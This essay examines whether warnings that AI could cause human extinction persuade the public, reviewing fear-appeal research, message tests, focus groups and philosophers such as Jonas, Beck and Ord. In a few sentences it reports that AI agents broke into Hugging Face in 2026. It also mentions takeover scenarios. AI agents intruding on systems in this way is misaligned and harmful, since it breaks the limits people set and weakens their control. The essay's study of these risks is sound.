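Suppose a nurse reads on her phone that the companies building AI admit it could kill everyone within ten years. She could hardly rate the threat as more severe, but she may not feel susceptible to it, because she may take the claim for science fiction and scroll on unafraid. If she does believe it, she will look for something to do. The message doesn't include anything she can do, so she relies on her experience, which is that technology companies do what they like. The model predicts that she will then manage her fear. She might avoid news about AI, remember that people also worried about the millennium bug, or conclude that the companies are trying to attract investment.

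The message could also ask her to call her senator before Thursday's vote on a bill that would require outside inspectors to approve the most powerful systems before anyone trains them. The senator is undecided, and the message includes the office's telephone number. She can easily make the call, so self-efficacy is no longer a problem, but response efficacy still is. She has to believe much more than she would to use sunscreen: that her call might sway the senator, that the senator's vote might pass the bill, that the companies would obey the inspectors, and that a laboratory abroad wouldn't build the same system a year later.

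A larger threat makes it harder to offer a remedy that people find adequate. In Witte's model, people weigh the remedy against the danger, so a phone call that seems a reasonable response to higher electricity bills may look feeble against human extinction.

People living near a hazard seem to want information about protection as well as about the danger. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure citizens that their countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites, in which 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43 percent asked about preventing accidents and about the consequences of exposure to radioactivity.

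### What the meta-analyses found

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) combined results from more than a hundred articles to estimate the average effect of frightening messages. The abridged French version, Allen and Witte's *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), gives the main results as correlations. Stronger fear appeals went with more change in attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15). These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.15 means that the strength of the message accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in people's behaviour.

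Stronger fear appeals also produced more avoidance, denial and reactance, with a correlation of 0.20. Frightening messages therefore increased both persuasion and defensiveness, and people who reacted more defensively were less likely to follow the advice. This much fits the model, as does the finding that messages with weaker efficacy provoked more defensiveness.

The evidence for the critical point is much weaker. Witte's model predicts that a high threat makes a message more persuasive when efficacy is high and less persuasive when it is low. Allen and Witte's review found no statistically significant interaction between threat and efficacy. Unexpectedly, messages with a high threat and low efficacy were still more persuasive than messages with a low threat and low efficacy. Allen and Witte suggest that too few studies had tested the combination to detect an interaction. That may be true,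 but their review still did not confirm the model's most distinctive prediction.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled a larger set of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour than people who saw a milder message or none. This means the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect is close to the earlier result when both are on the same scale.

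Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether a fear appeal needs to offer a remedy. They found that fear appeals work better when they include a statement about efficacy, but they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, including when that statement was missing. The average result therefore contradicts critics who say that frightening people is counterproductive, at least for the sort of message that researchers have tested.

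Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, measuring effects on intentions and behaviour only. Fear appeals had a stronger effect when they told people that the recommended action works. Telling people that they could do it made no difference. Perhaps participants already knew that they could get a vaccination or put on sunscreen, and needed persuading only that it was worth doing. If the same holds for AI, a campaign gains little by explaining how easy a petition is to sign and more by explaining why it might change anything.

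These averages have limitations. The participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples were 23 years old on average, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of fear. Allen and Witte point out that most participants had to pay attention to the message, whereas a television viewer can change the channel. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion, and researchers measure it less often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which recorded what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. A stricter meta-analysis from 2013, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, found no significant overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour, but it included only eight comparisons.

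### Frightening messages about the climate

Climate change is closer to the AI case because nobody can stop it alone. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied how people in Britain responded to pictures of climate change in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). Frightening images caught people's attention but did little to engage them personally. Images that connected with everyday concerns engaged them more. The research relied heavily on what small groups of people said about pictures, so it is better evidence of how a message makes people feel than of what they do afterwards.

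Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages can make some people doubt climate change itself. They gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. The dire ending increased scepticism among students who strongly believed that the world is just. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe harming innocent people contradicts this belief, and that doubting the catastrophe removes the contradiction. But the dire ending was both more frightening and less hopeful, so the lack of solutions may have caused the scepticism. Both samples were also small for an effect that appears only in some people, with only 45 participants in the second experiment.

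In a far larger study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A doom-and-gloom message increased sharing of climate information the most. None of the interventions got people to work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. The study did not repeat Feinberg and Willer's design, so it can't settle whether believers in a just world react differently. But it does suggest that a frightening message can get people to share information without getting them to do anything that takes effort.

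### From personal health to political choice

The health findings are a better guide to whether people will believe an AI warning than to whether they will campaign on it. Sunscreen protects the wearer regardless of what others do, but a letter to a senator does almost nothing unless many other people write too, and even then the law may fail. Response efficacy in politics therefore depends on other people, and campaigners can't easily promise what those people will do.

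The two fields also differ on what counts as success. Health campaigners want people to follow their advice. Witte lists angry protests by people living beside a nuclear reactor as a form of reactance, meaning a failure to deal with the danger. A campaigner who wants the reactor closed would call the same protest a success. So when a health researcher reports that a message provoked defiance, someone working in politics would need to know whom people were defying.

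In health research, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single act than for a repeated one. This may favour political campaigners who want people to vote in a referendum or phone a legislator. But most lasting laws on dangerous technology also need some sustained campaigning, which requires people to act repeatedly over years.

Two experiments on AI and jobs, neither of which mentioned extinction, directly tested whether worry affects people's politics. Both assigned people to messages at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the messages' effects.

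Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some read a statement by an invented politician who predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on whether people were willing to sign one of the petitions the survey offered. Across the whole sample, about 43 percent said they would sign one, but only around 3 percent did.

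The effect on opinion didn't last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and either might have overwhelmed the effect of a few paragraphs about automation, though any real campaign also has to compete with events like these.

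Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI replacing workers when it is forecast to happen sooner. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three groups that experts expected AI to replace human workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and gave the fourth no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern but did not measurably change policy preferences.

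When Menon and Zhang looked at the dates separately, only 2060 raised worry significantly above the level in the group given no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they suggest that people may have found the distant forecast more believable. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because one of two similar effects can narrowly reach significance while the other narrowly misses it. The safer reading is that bringing the date forward by 34 years did not increase worry, which should discourage campaigners from naming an early date. However, the participants were thinking about their jobs, and people may respond differently to a date for extinction.

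### Seismic's ranking and the Harvard event

The Seismic Foundation's message test, in which extinction ranked last, is the most direct evidence that the public doesn't respond to extinction warnings. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

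Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A best-worst test measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Seismic's test had no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to sign a petition. Participants were also guessing what would move them, and they may have guessed wrong. The jobs theme ranked first, for example, but Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

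Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could also affect the theme's score. One message about an AI therapist scored badly enough to pull down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its other messages as best and worst almost equally often. A better-worded message about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not high enough to beat the jobs theme.

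Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, seem to have found the opposite. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

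The median estimate's rise from 50 to 70 percent makes the change look larger than it was. People chose between ranges, which Kestin and Soares represent by their midpoints, so the median rose a full step when the middle answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the next one up. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

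The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to persuasion, but the pattern among newcomers is what one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time.

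The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed. There was also no comparison group, and Soares was one of the two researchers. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for high ones.

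The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Seismic's participants read a sentence or so about extinction and compared it with sentences about other things. The Harvard audience heard an hour of argument and compared its opinions before and after. The lecture could have made a woman more worried about extinction without making her rank it any higher as a reason to act. She could leave believing that the risk was 70 percent and still say, in Seismic's test, that a message about her children's safety would be more likely to make her phone her senator.

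The audiences also differed, so results from one may not apply to the other. An hour's talk might have no effect on a random group of Americans, or it might affect them more, since most would be new to the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines show that a short text can raise worry about catastrophe in people who hadn't chosen to attend a lecture. Settling the question would require randomly assigning people to an hour on extinction, jobs or something unrelated, then finding out a month later what they believed and whether they had contacted anyone.

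### Whether people avoid extinction because they fear death

Trippenbach and colleagues think their result reflects something deep in human psychology. They give three reasons why extinction warnings fail: people underestimate exponential growth, engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and avoid reminders of death. The last reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against anxiety about death by holding on to their self-esteem and their view of the world. They conclude that most people will probably dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". In a footnote they go further and suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

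The experimental evidence for terror management theory is uncertain. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. Researchers then check whether the first group defends its culture more strongly, for instance by disliking a foreigner who criticises their country. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 such experiments and found a fairly large average effect, a correlation of about 0.35. But if journals mostly published experiments that found an effect, that average is too high.

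*Many Labs 4* (2022), a project by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated one classic experiment of this kind in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. The effect did not appear, even where the theory's originators had advised on the procedure. Its defenders objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's own plan required, and that the effect appeared under a stricter reading of the plan. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory supported by hundreds of experiments, but the theory is a poor basis for claims about what most people are incapable of.

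Tannenbaum and colleagues provide a more relevant test, because their experiments used persuasive messages rather than essays about dying. The messages mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples. Terror management theory predicts that mentioning death helps messages that recommend something good for self-esteem, such as dieting, and harms those that ask people to give up something good for it, such as tanning. It also predicts that messages mentioning death work better after a delay, once the urge to push the thought away has passed. The data supported none of these predictions.

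Seismic's own findings also fit this explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction kill many people too, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The news stories that finally sent people searching for "AI regulation" were about young people's suicides. A defender could answer that readers of those stories were thinking about somebody else's death. That answer would save the theory, but it also supports another of Trippenbach and colleagues' reasons, that people engage with dangers they can picture in their own lives. This reason explains the ranking well enough without the fear of death.

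### When the danger becomes believable

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 give another reason to doubt that fear was the main obstacle. The research firm Engagious held dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. Its script in late July argued that people should worry about catastrophic AI because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

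By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, details of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

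In the terms of Witte's model, the conservatives in July seem to have had no fear to control, because they didn't think the threat was real. If they had been defending themselves against a danger they secretly believed in, a vivid example should have made them more defensive, but it apparently made them less so. Campaigners can't tell from outside whether people shrug off a warning out of fear or the lack of it. Allen and Witte therefore advise measuring denial and avoidance alongside agreement, since people who doubt the threat need better evidence of it, while people who fear it need a better remedy.

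Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are poor for estimating how many people reason that way. Engagious does not give the number of participants, and they were not randomly assigned to the scripts. The scripts also differed in more than the break-in. In August the researchers admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. Either change might have made the rest of the script easier to accept. A randomised experiment that varied only the source of the warning would be cheap to run and much more informative.

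Even in July, participants supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so fear wasn't necessary for agreement. Their doubts were mostly about whether the policies would work. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. These doubts concern response efficacy, the kind of efficacy that mattered in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, and another frightening example would not resolve them.

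### Calming the fear to talk about control

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends almost the opposite of a warning in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It advises defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In its focus groups and interviews, people who had said AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this explanation. They talked less about machines dominating humanity and more about how people could decide to use the technology.

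The publication date can mislead, because the research ran from July 2022 to August 2024, before the incidents of 2026, according to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement. The three survey experiments had 7,867 participants, but they tested explanations of how AI works and why it can be biased, not warnings of extinction. The evidence that fear subsided comes mainly from the conversations, including six group sessions with a total of 36 people. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21 percent said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI.

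The reassurance also rests on a weak argument, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they were aware of anything. Someone who stops worrying about losing control of AI on hearing that it has no feelings hasn't learned anything about the risk. FrameWorks regards takeover as an "unrealized dystopian" concern that distracts from bias, so it may see no harm in this, but anyone who thinks the risk is real would.

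FrameWorks also recommends explaining that people choose the training data, design and test AI systems, and decide what to use them for, which doesn't require playing down the danger. In its survey experiments, this explanation made people less likely to think that AI runs without human involvement. A campaigner could add the explanation to a warning, so that frightened listeners also hear that the danger comes from decisions people are making and could make differently.

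## How a warning about survival becomes a debate about what to choose

Advocates who expect a warning to start a wider debate rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. It goes roughly like this:

1. People's decisions create the danger, so people could decide otherwise.
2. Somebody is making those decisions now, so everyone else can question their right to make them.
3. A society that avoids the danger could still end up in any of several futures, so its members must ask which one they want.

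Each of these conclusions needs an added assumption. Someone can accept the warning completely, reject the assumptions, and see no reason for a debate.

### What the argument takes for granted

The race to build more powerful AI may resemble a traffic jam, which drivers create but no single driver can end. If every company would rather slow down but expects its rivals to carry on, human decisions cause the whole danger, yet no single company can remove it. The claim that people could decide otherwise therefore assumes that some larger body, such as a legislature or several governments together, can change what all the companies do. Advocates who call the race unstoppable to sound more urgent contradict that assumption and undermine their own case.

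Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people can steer technology. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Jedlička complains that recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe leave out organised resistance, which has accompanied disruptive technologies since English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811. But the looms stayed, so his history is better evidence that people resist technology than that their resistance succeeds.

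If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could decide how to use a superintelligence once it existed, so the only decision left is whether to build it. That makes it more urgent to ask who gave a few companies the right to make that decision. It also narrows the debate, because much of what people care about in schools, hospitals and workplaces is how AI is used.

Some warnings obscure the decision-makers. Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, called science-fiction scenarios of AI catastrophe "primarily a vessel for fear" and said they don't point to realistic changes in policy. His example is a newspaper article that asked readers to imagine rogue AIs breaking out and designing a virus. In such a story, the AI makes all the decisions, and the executives who approved its training never appear. Butterick represents people suing AI companies, so he has his own reasons to draw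 attention to what the companies do, but his criticism seems right. Writers can easily address it by including the executives in the story.

A warning about AI might lead people to demand better experts without starting any public debate. Airline passengers trust engineers and inspectors with their lives, and those who fear a crash ask for better inspectors. Hardly any of them want a vote on the design of the wing. To start a debate that questions the companies' authority, advocates also have to argue that the decision is partly about values and that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in whether to take it. The second claim is more persuasive for AI than for aircraft, because people who are afraid of a plane crash can travel another way, but they have no similar way to avoid the risk from AI.

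Avoiding extinction obviously leaves several futures open, but a society doesn't have to choose among them deliberately. It could leave the matter to companies and their customers, or ban the technology and carry on as before without asking whether the present arrangement is any good. A deliberate choice matters most when early decisions are hard to undo. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's railway companies, which fought over the distance between the rails until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. Trains in Britain still run on the gauge it chose. If early decisions about AI last as long, a society that puts off choosing may have to live with a choice somebody else made.

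The argument is also a little misleading in suggesting that people first make themselves safe and then choose a future. A society that picks a way to become safe has already made part of the long-run choice, perhaps without noticing. If inspectors enforced a ban by watching every large data centre in the world, they would hold lasting power over everyone who uses computers. If governments allowed a single international laboratory, whoever ran it would hold that power instead. If companies agreed to pace themselves, they would stay in charge.

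### Learning what matters by imagining its loss

Even if we grant every assumption, the argument shows only that a question exists, and frightened people may never ask it. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought fear itself could lead them to ask it.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) starts from a change in what human beings can do. He recalls the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at people's skill with ships, ploughs and nets. In the play, the earth and the sea recover from everything people do to them. Jonas argues that because people's actions mostly affected their neighbours and contemporaries, ethics dealt only with them, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared generations later.

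The effects of modern technology accumulate, are often irreversible, and may affect the whole biosphere and the survival of the species. People's power to act also now exceeds their power to predict, so they have a duty to learn what they can and to admit what they don't know. Jonas concludes that morality must enter "the realm of making" through public policy, over longer spans of time than policy has ever had to handle. If he is right, decisions about what to build are political as well as technical, which is one of the assumptions behind the argument from survival to choice.

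In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas developed a "heuristics of fear", which uses fear as a method of discovery. It holds that we recognise what is relevant when we perceive that it is at stake (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Jonas thought people identify evils more easily than goods, so moral thinking should consult fears before hopes. He meant a deliberate fear, unlike panic, in which you make an effort to picture a distant harm, often to people not yet born, and let the picture move you.

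Suppose a mother has no opinion about AI tutors. Then she imagines her daughter finishing school without ever having had a teacher who knew her, and it bothers her more than she expected. She has learned she values something about schools besides the lessons, and she can now argue for it.

Extinction is a poor subject for this exercise. It would destroy everything at once, so by imagining it the mother learns only that she wants her daughter to live, which she already knew. Jonas's method seems to work better with a specific loss, and he goes on to use it that way in his essay. He considers a world in which medicine has abolished death. Nobody there need be suffering, but there would be room for hardly any births, and so for hardly any people seeing the world for the first time. A reader who minds this has learned something about the future she wants that she could not have learned from a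 warning of extinction.

Fear also doesn't settle who should choose, since a person can learn from it what she values and then leave the decision to a strongman. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices an ecological crisis might require, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny, or even a noble lie, might do better. Some defenders read these passages as further attempts to frighten people into acting while they could still act freely.

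### Bostrom's bad survivals and Ord's long reflection

Nick Bostrom moves from survival to choice by defining existential catastrophe to include more than extinction. In a 2013 article, he divided such catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, everyone dies. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. In flawed realisation, humanity develops the technology but ends up in a bad state that it cannot repair. In subsequent ruination, it reaches a good state and then wrecks it.

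Of the classes of existential risk, flawed realisation most clearly depends on a view of which futures are desirable. Bostrom doesn't try to provide one. He thinks we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, so he puts great weight on keeping the ability to find out and to change course.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord turned a similar idea into a sequence of steps. Humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then spend a long time, perhaps many generations, working out what kind of future would be best. Humanity should commit itself to an answer only after this period, which he calls the Long Reflection. Ord expects that ordinary life would go on during it and that many people would take only a passing interest.

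It makes sense not to rush a permanent decision, but Ord's sequence may not help an advocate who wants a public debate now, because it gives a worried public a respectable reason to postpone it. The sequence also depends on humanity becoming safe without settling much of its future in the process, and the examples of the inspectors and the single laboratory suggest that this would be difficult. It might work better to apply Ord's caution to the safety measures themselves. For example, a ban that lapses unless legislators renew it leaves more choices open than a permanent world authority does, even if both prevent disaster equally well.

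### Beck's emancipatory catastrophism

Jonas wrote about individuals who imagine a loss, while the German sociologist Ulrich Beck described how whole societies might change when they expect one. Beck (2015) argues in *Emancipatory catastrophism* that talk about "bads" such as climate change can produce "common goods" as a side effect.

In Beck's account, the expectation of a global catastrophe violates unwritten norms that people hold sacred. This causes what he calls an anthropological shock, in which many people feel that a horrendous event has permanently marked their memory and irrevocably changed their future. A social catharsis may follow, in which people connect things they had thought of as separate and arrive at new standards of what is acceptable.

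Beck's main example is Hurricane Katrina, which hit the coast of Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Researchers had already documented that some groups were more vulnerable to floods than others, but according to Beck, nobody had treated flooding as a matter of environmental justice. After the storm, scholars and activists connected ecological danger with the history of racism, which Americans had discussed separately. Two of them, Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray, wrote of a "race flood" that had run through American institutions since colonial times. The flood that had seemed natural now looked partly like the result of decisions about who lived where and whom the authorities protected. Other scholars began to think about floods elsewhere in the same way, and Beck sees in this a new standard of global justice.

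Beck insists that none of this happens automatically. Activists and other "carrier groups" have to interpret the event for everyone else. They succeed only if they can say what kind of threat it is, who the victims are and what they have to do with the rest of us, who is responsible, and what people and organisations everywhere should do about it.

His evidence for the catharsis is mostly academic writing, and he describes the literature on floods and injustice as small but growing. This shows that some scholars and activists changed their minds about floods, but not that voters or legislators did. Katrina is also an odd example for a theory about *expecting* catastrophe, because the storm had already killed well over a thousand people. AI campaigners have had to rely mostly on the expectation of catastrophe, helped since July 2026 by a break-in that hurt nobody.

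Katrina raised questions of justice because it harmed some people far more than others, whereas extinction would harm everyone and leave no group with a special grievance. Beck's idea of "organised irresponsibility" offers a way round this. In climate politics, he says, the people who create a risk are separate from those who bear it and don't have to answer to them. An AI executive would die along with everyone else, so the phrase fits extinction less well than it fits rising seas. But AI campaigners can still point to an injustice in who gains and who decides, because the executive gets a far larger share of the profits if things go well and the public has no real part in the decision.

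Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 fits Beck's account better than Katrina does, because the accident led to an argument about what sort of country to live in. The government shut the country's oldest reactors and appointed an ethics commission, which included Beck, to advise on the future of energy. The commission treated the use of nuclear power as a question of social values first and of technology and economics second, and recommended giving it up within a decade. In his later article, Beck similarly suggests that closing reactors may be reasonable whether or not they are safer than the Japanese ones, because it deals with the problem of spent fuel and because he sees wind and solar power as a renewal of modern life.

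Germany, however, had a strong anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and had already passed one law to phase out nuclear power before Fukushima. The French saw the same pictures of the accident and kept their reactors. The accident itself seems to have influenced each country's decision less than the people who were ready to interpret it.

### Shocks that lead elsewhere

Beck's friends raised some of the best objections. Levy (2016), in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, dislikes the word "emancipatory" because it implies that the outcome will be good and that societies move towards it along a fixed path. He prefers "cosmopolitan catastrophism", which means only that catastrophes make people notice how much they depend on others across borders. He expects some of those people to react by turning back to the nation. In his view, whether a particular shock changes anything is an empirical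 question.

Levy and Natan Sznaider have also argued that memories of the Holocaust spread around the world from the early 1980s and helped to form the human-rights institutions of the 1990s, about half a century after the murders. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long for a society to rethink its values.

*Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis* (Mythen and Walklate, 2016) applies Beck's ideas to the war in Syria. In September 2015 news media around the world showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned as his family fled. Crowds in German cities welcomed refugees with toys and chocolate. The British prime minister, David Cameron, had tried to keep refugees out but agreed to take 20,000 Syrians over five years. Meanwhile, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, defended closed borders as a way to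 keep Europe Christian.

On 13 November terrorists killed 130 people in Paris. The police found a Syrian passport near one attacker's body, and politicians and journalists speculated, wrongly, that the attackers were Syrian migrants. Several European governments tightened their borders. About ten weeks earlier, a different shock had led some countries to accept more refugees, and the attacks helped to reverse that.

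Mythen and Walklate conclude that the patchy response suggests limits to the process Beck had in mind, and that the changes he describes can be both harmful and progressive. They think he overstates how new the modern world is, but they remain sympathetic and want other researchers to use his concepts. Their example weakens his theory more than their tone suggests. If a shock can push the same public towards generosity and then towards building fences, the theory can't predict which way an AI disaster would push it. A government might respond by asking citizens what they want, or by secretly taking over the laboratories.

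The outcome may depend on which carrier groups are ready to take up the debate. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued in February that the American left had largely refused to engage with AI. He was agreeing with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written that the interesting discussion of humanity's long-range future was taking place on the right. The bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September makes the claim look dated, though one bill doesn't show broad engagement on the left. If Kagan-Kans was even partly right, the debate lacked people who habitually ask who will lose from a change, a question that a warning that everyone will die doesn't raise by itself.

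### The questions in the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

Two well-known AI appeals are meant to lead readers from concern about survival to debate about what future to choose. The questions they raise can be sorted by whether each would remain if AI could neither kill people nor escape human control.

| Appeal | Question or condition | If AI were safe and controllable | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
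| March 2023 letter | Should machines flood our information channels with propaganda? | Remains, since people could still use AI this way | Choice |
| March 2023 letter | Should we automate all jobs, even fulfilling ones? | Remains | Choice |
| March 2023 letter | Should we develop minds that might outsmart and replace us? | Partly remains, since safe machines could still make people obsolete | Both |
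| March 2023 letter | Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? | Disappears | Survival |
| October 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control | Already satisfied, once scientists agreed | Survival |
| October 2025 statement | Strong public buy-in | Remains | Choice |

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter never uses the word "extinction", and at least half of its questions are about choice. It also challenges the companies' authority, saying that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A reader could fairly expect it to say how everyone else should make those decisions.

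The letter's proposals hardly turn its warning into a debate about what to choose. It asks AI laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing safety protocols, and asks developers to work with policymakers on regulators, audits, watermarks and liability for harm. These measures might keep people safe, but they would not settle whether to automate fulfilling jobs. The letter calls for well-funded institutions for "coping with" economic disruption, which assumes the disruption will come. It presents the pause as a way to "give society a chance to adapt", which is different from letting society choose its future. It also says that developers should build powerful systems only once "we" are confident of positive effects, without saying who decides what is positive.

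The 2025 statement is much shorter than the 2023 letter and in one respect bolder, because scientific agreement alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition. Someone who thought superintelligence was perfectly safe but found the prospect very depressing could still say no to it. The 2023 letter raised a question for such a person to consider but gave them no power to block development.

"Buy-in" is a weak word for this power, though, because it usually means agreeing to a plan that somebody else has made. The statement doesn't include a way to measure it, and a referendum, a vote in a legislature and an opinion poll could give different answers. The poll released with the statement doesn't help much. According to Hardin, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but that doesn't show what they would want afterwards. The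 institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 percent supported unregulated development. But a person can want regulation and still want to reach superintelligence first.

The people who signed the statement describe it in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", a reading that gives little weight to the public's consent. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, treated consent as the main point, complaining that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable.

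Several others said that superintelligence was unnecessary, because AI tools built for particular problems could provide the benefits in medicine and science. Here the campaign comes closest to a real debate about the future, since they compare two futures and prefer one. That preference is open to dispute: someone dying of a disease that no existing tool can cure may think superintelligence is worth the risk.

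On paper, then, both appeals make the move from survival to choice, but they don't provide anywhere for the public to do the choosing.

### Reaching the same debate without extinction

A society can also discuss its long-run direction without anyone first predicting its end. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, begin with institutions, meaning the established ways people organise knowledge, work and government. They think AI will transform society, but that how quickly it does so depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models become.

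Kapoor and colleagues object to two common attitudes. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same and therefore focus on slowing the technology down. Other people take the obstacles seriously but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, so that protecting them becomes a goal in itself. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that they can cope with AI and make good use of it.

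Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An optimist says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds the drugs, and the conversation usually stops there. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing, and how regulators would have to change. These questions soon involve values, such as how much risk patients should accept for earlier treatment. Patients and doctors can also contribute from experience, which nobody can do when the subject is extinction.

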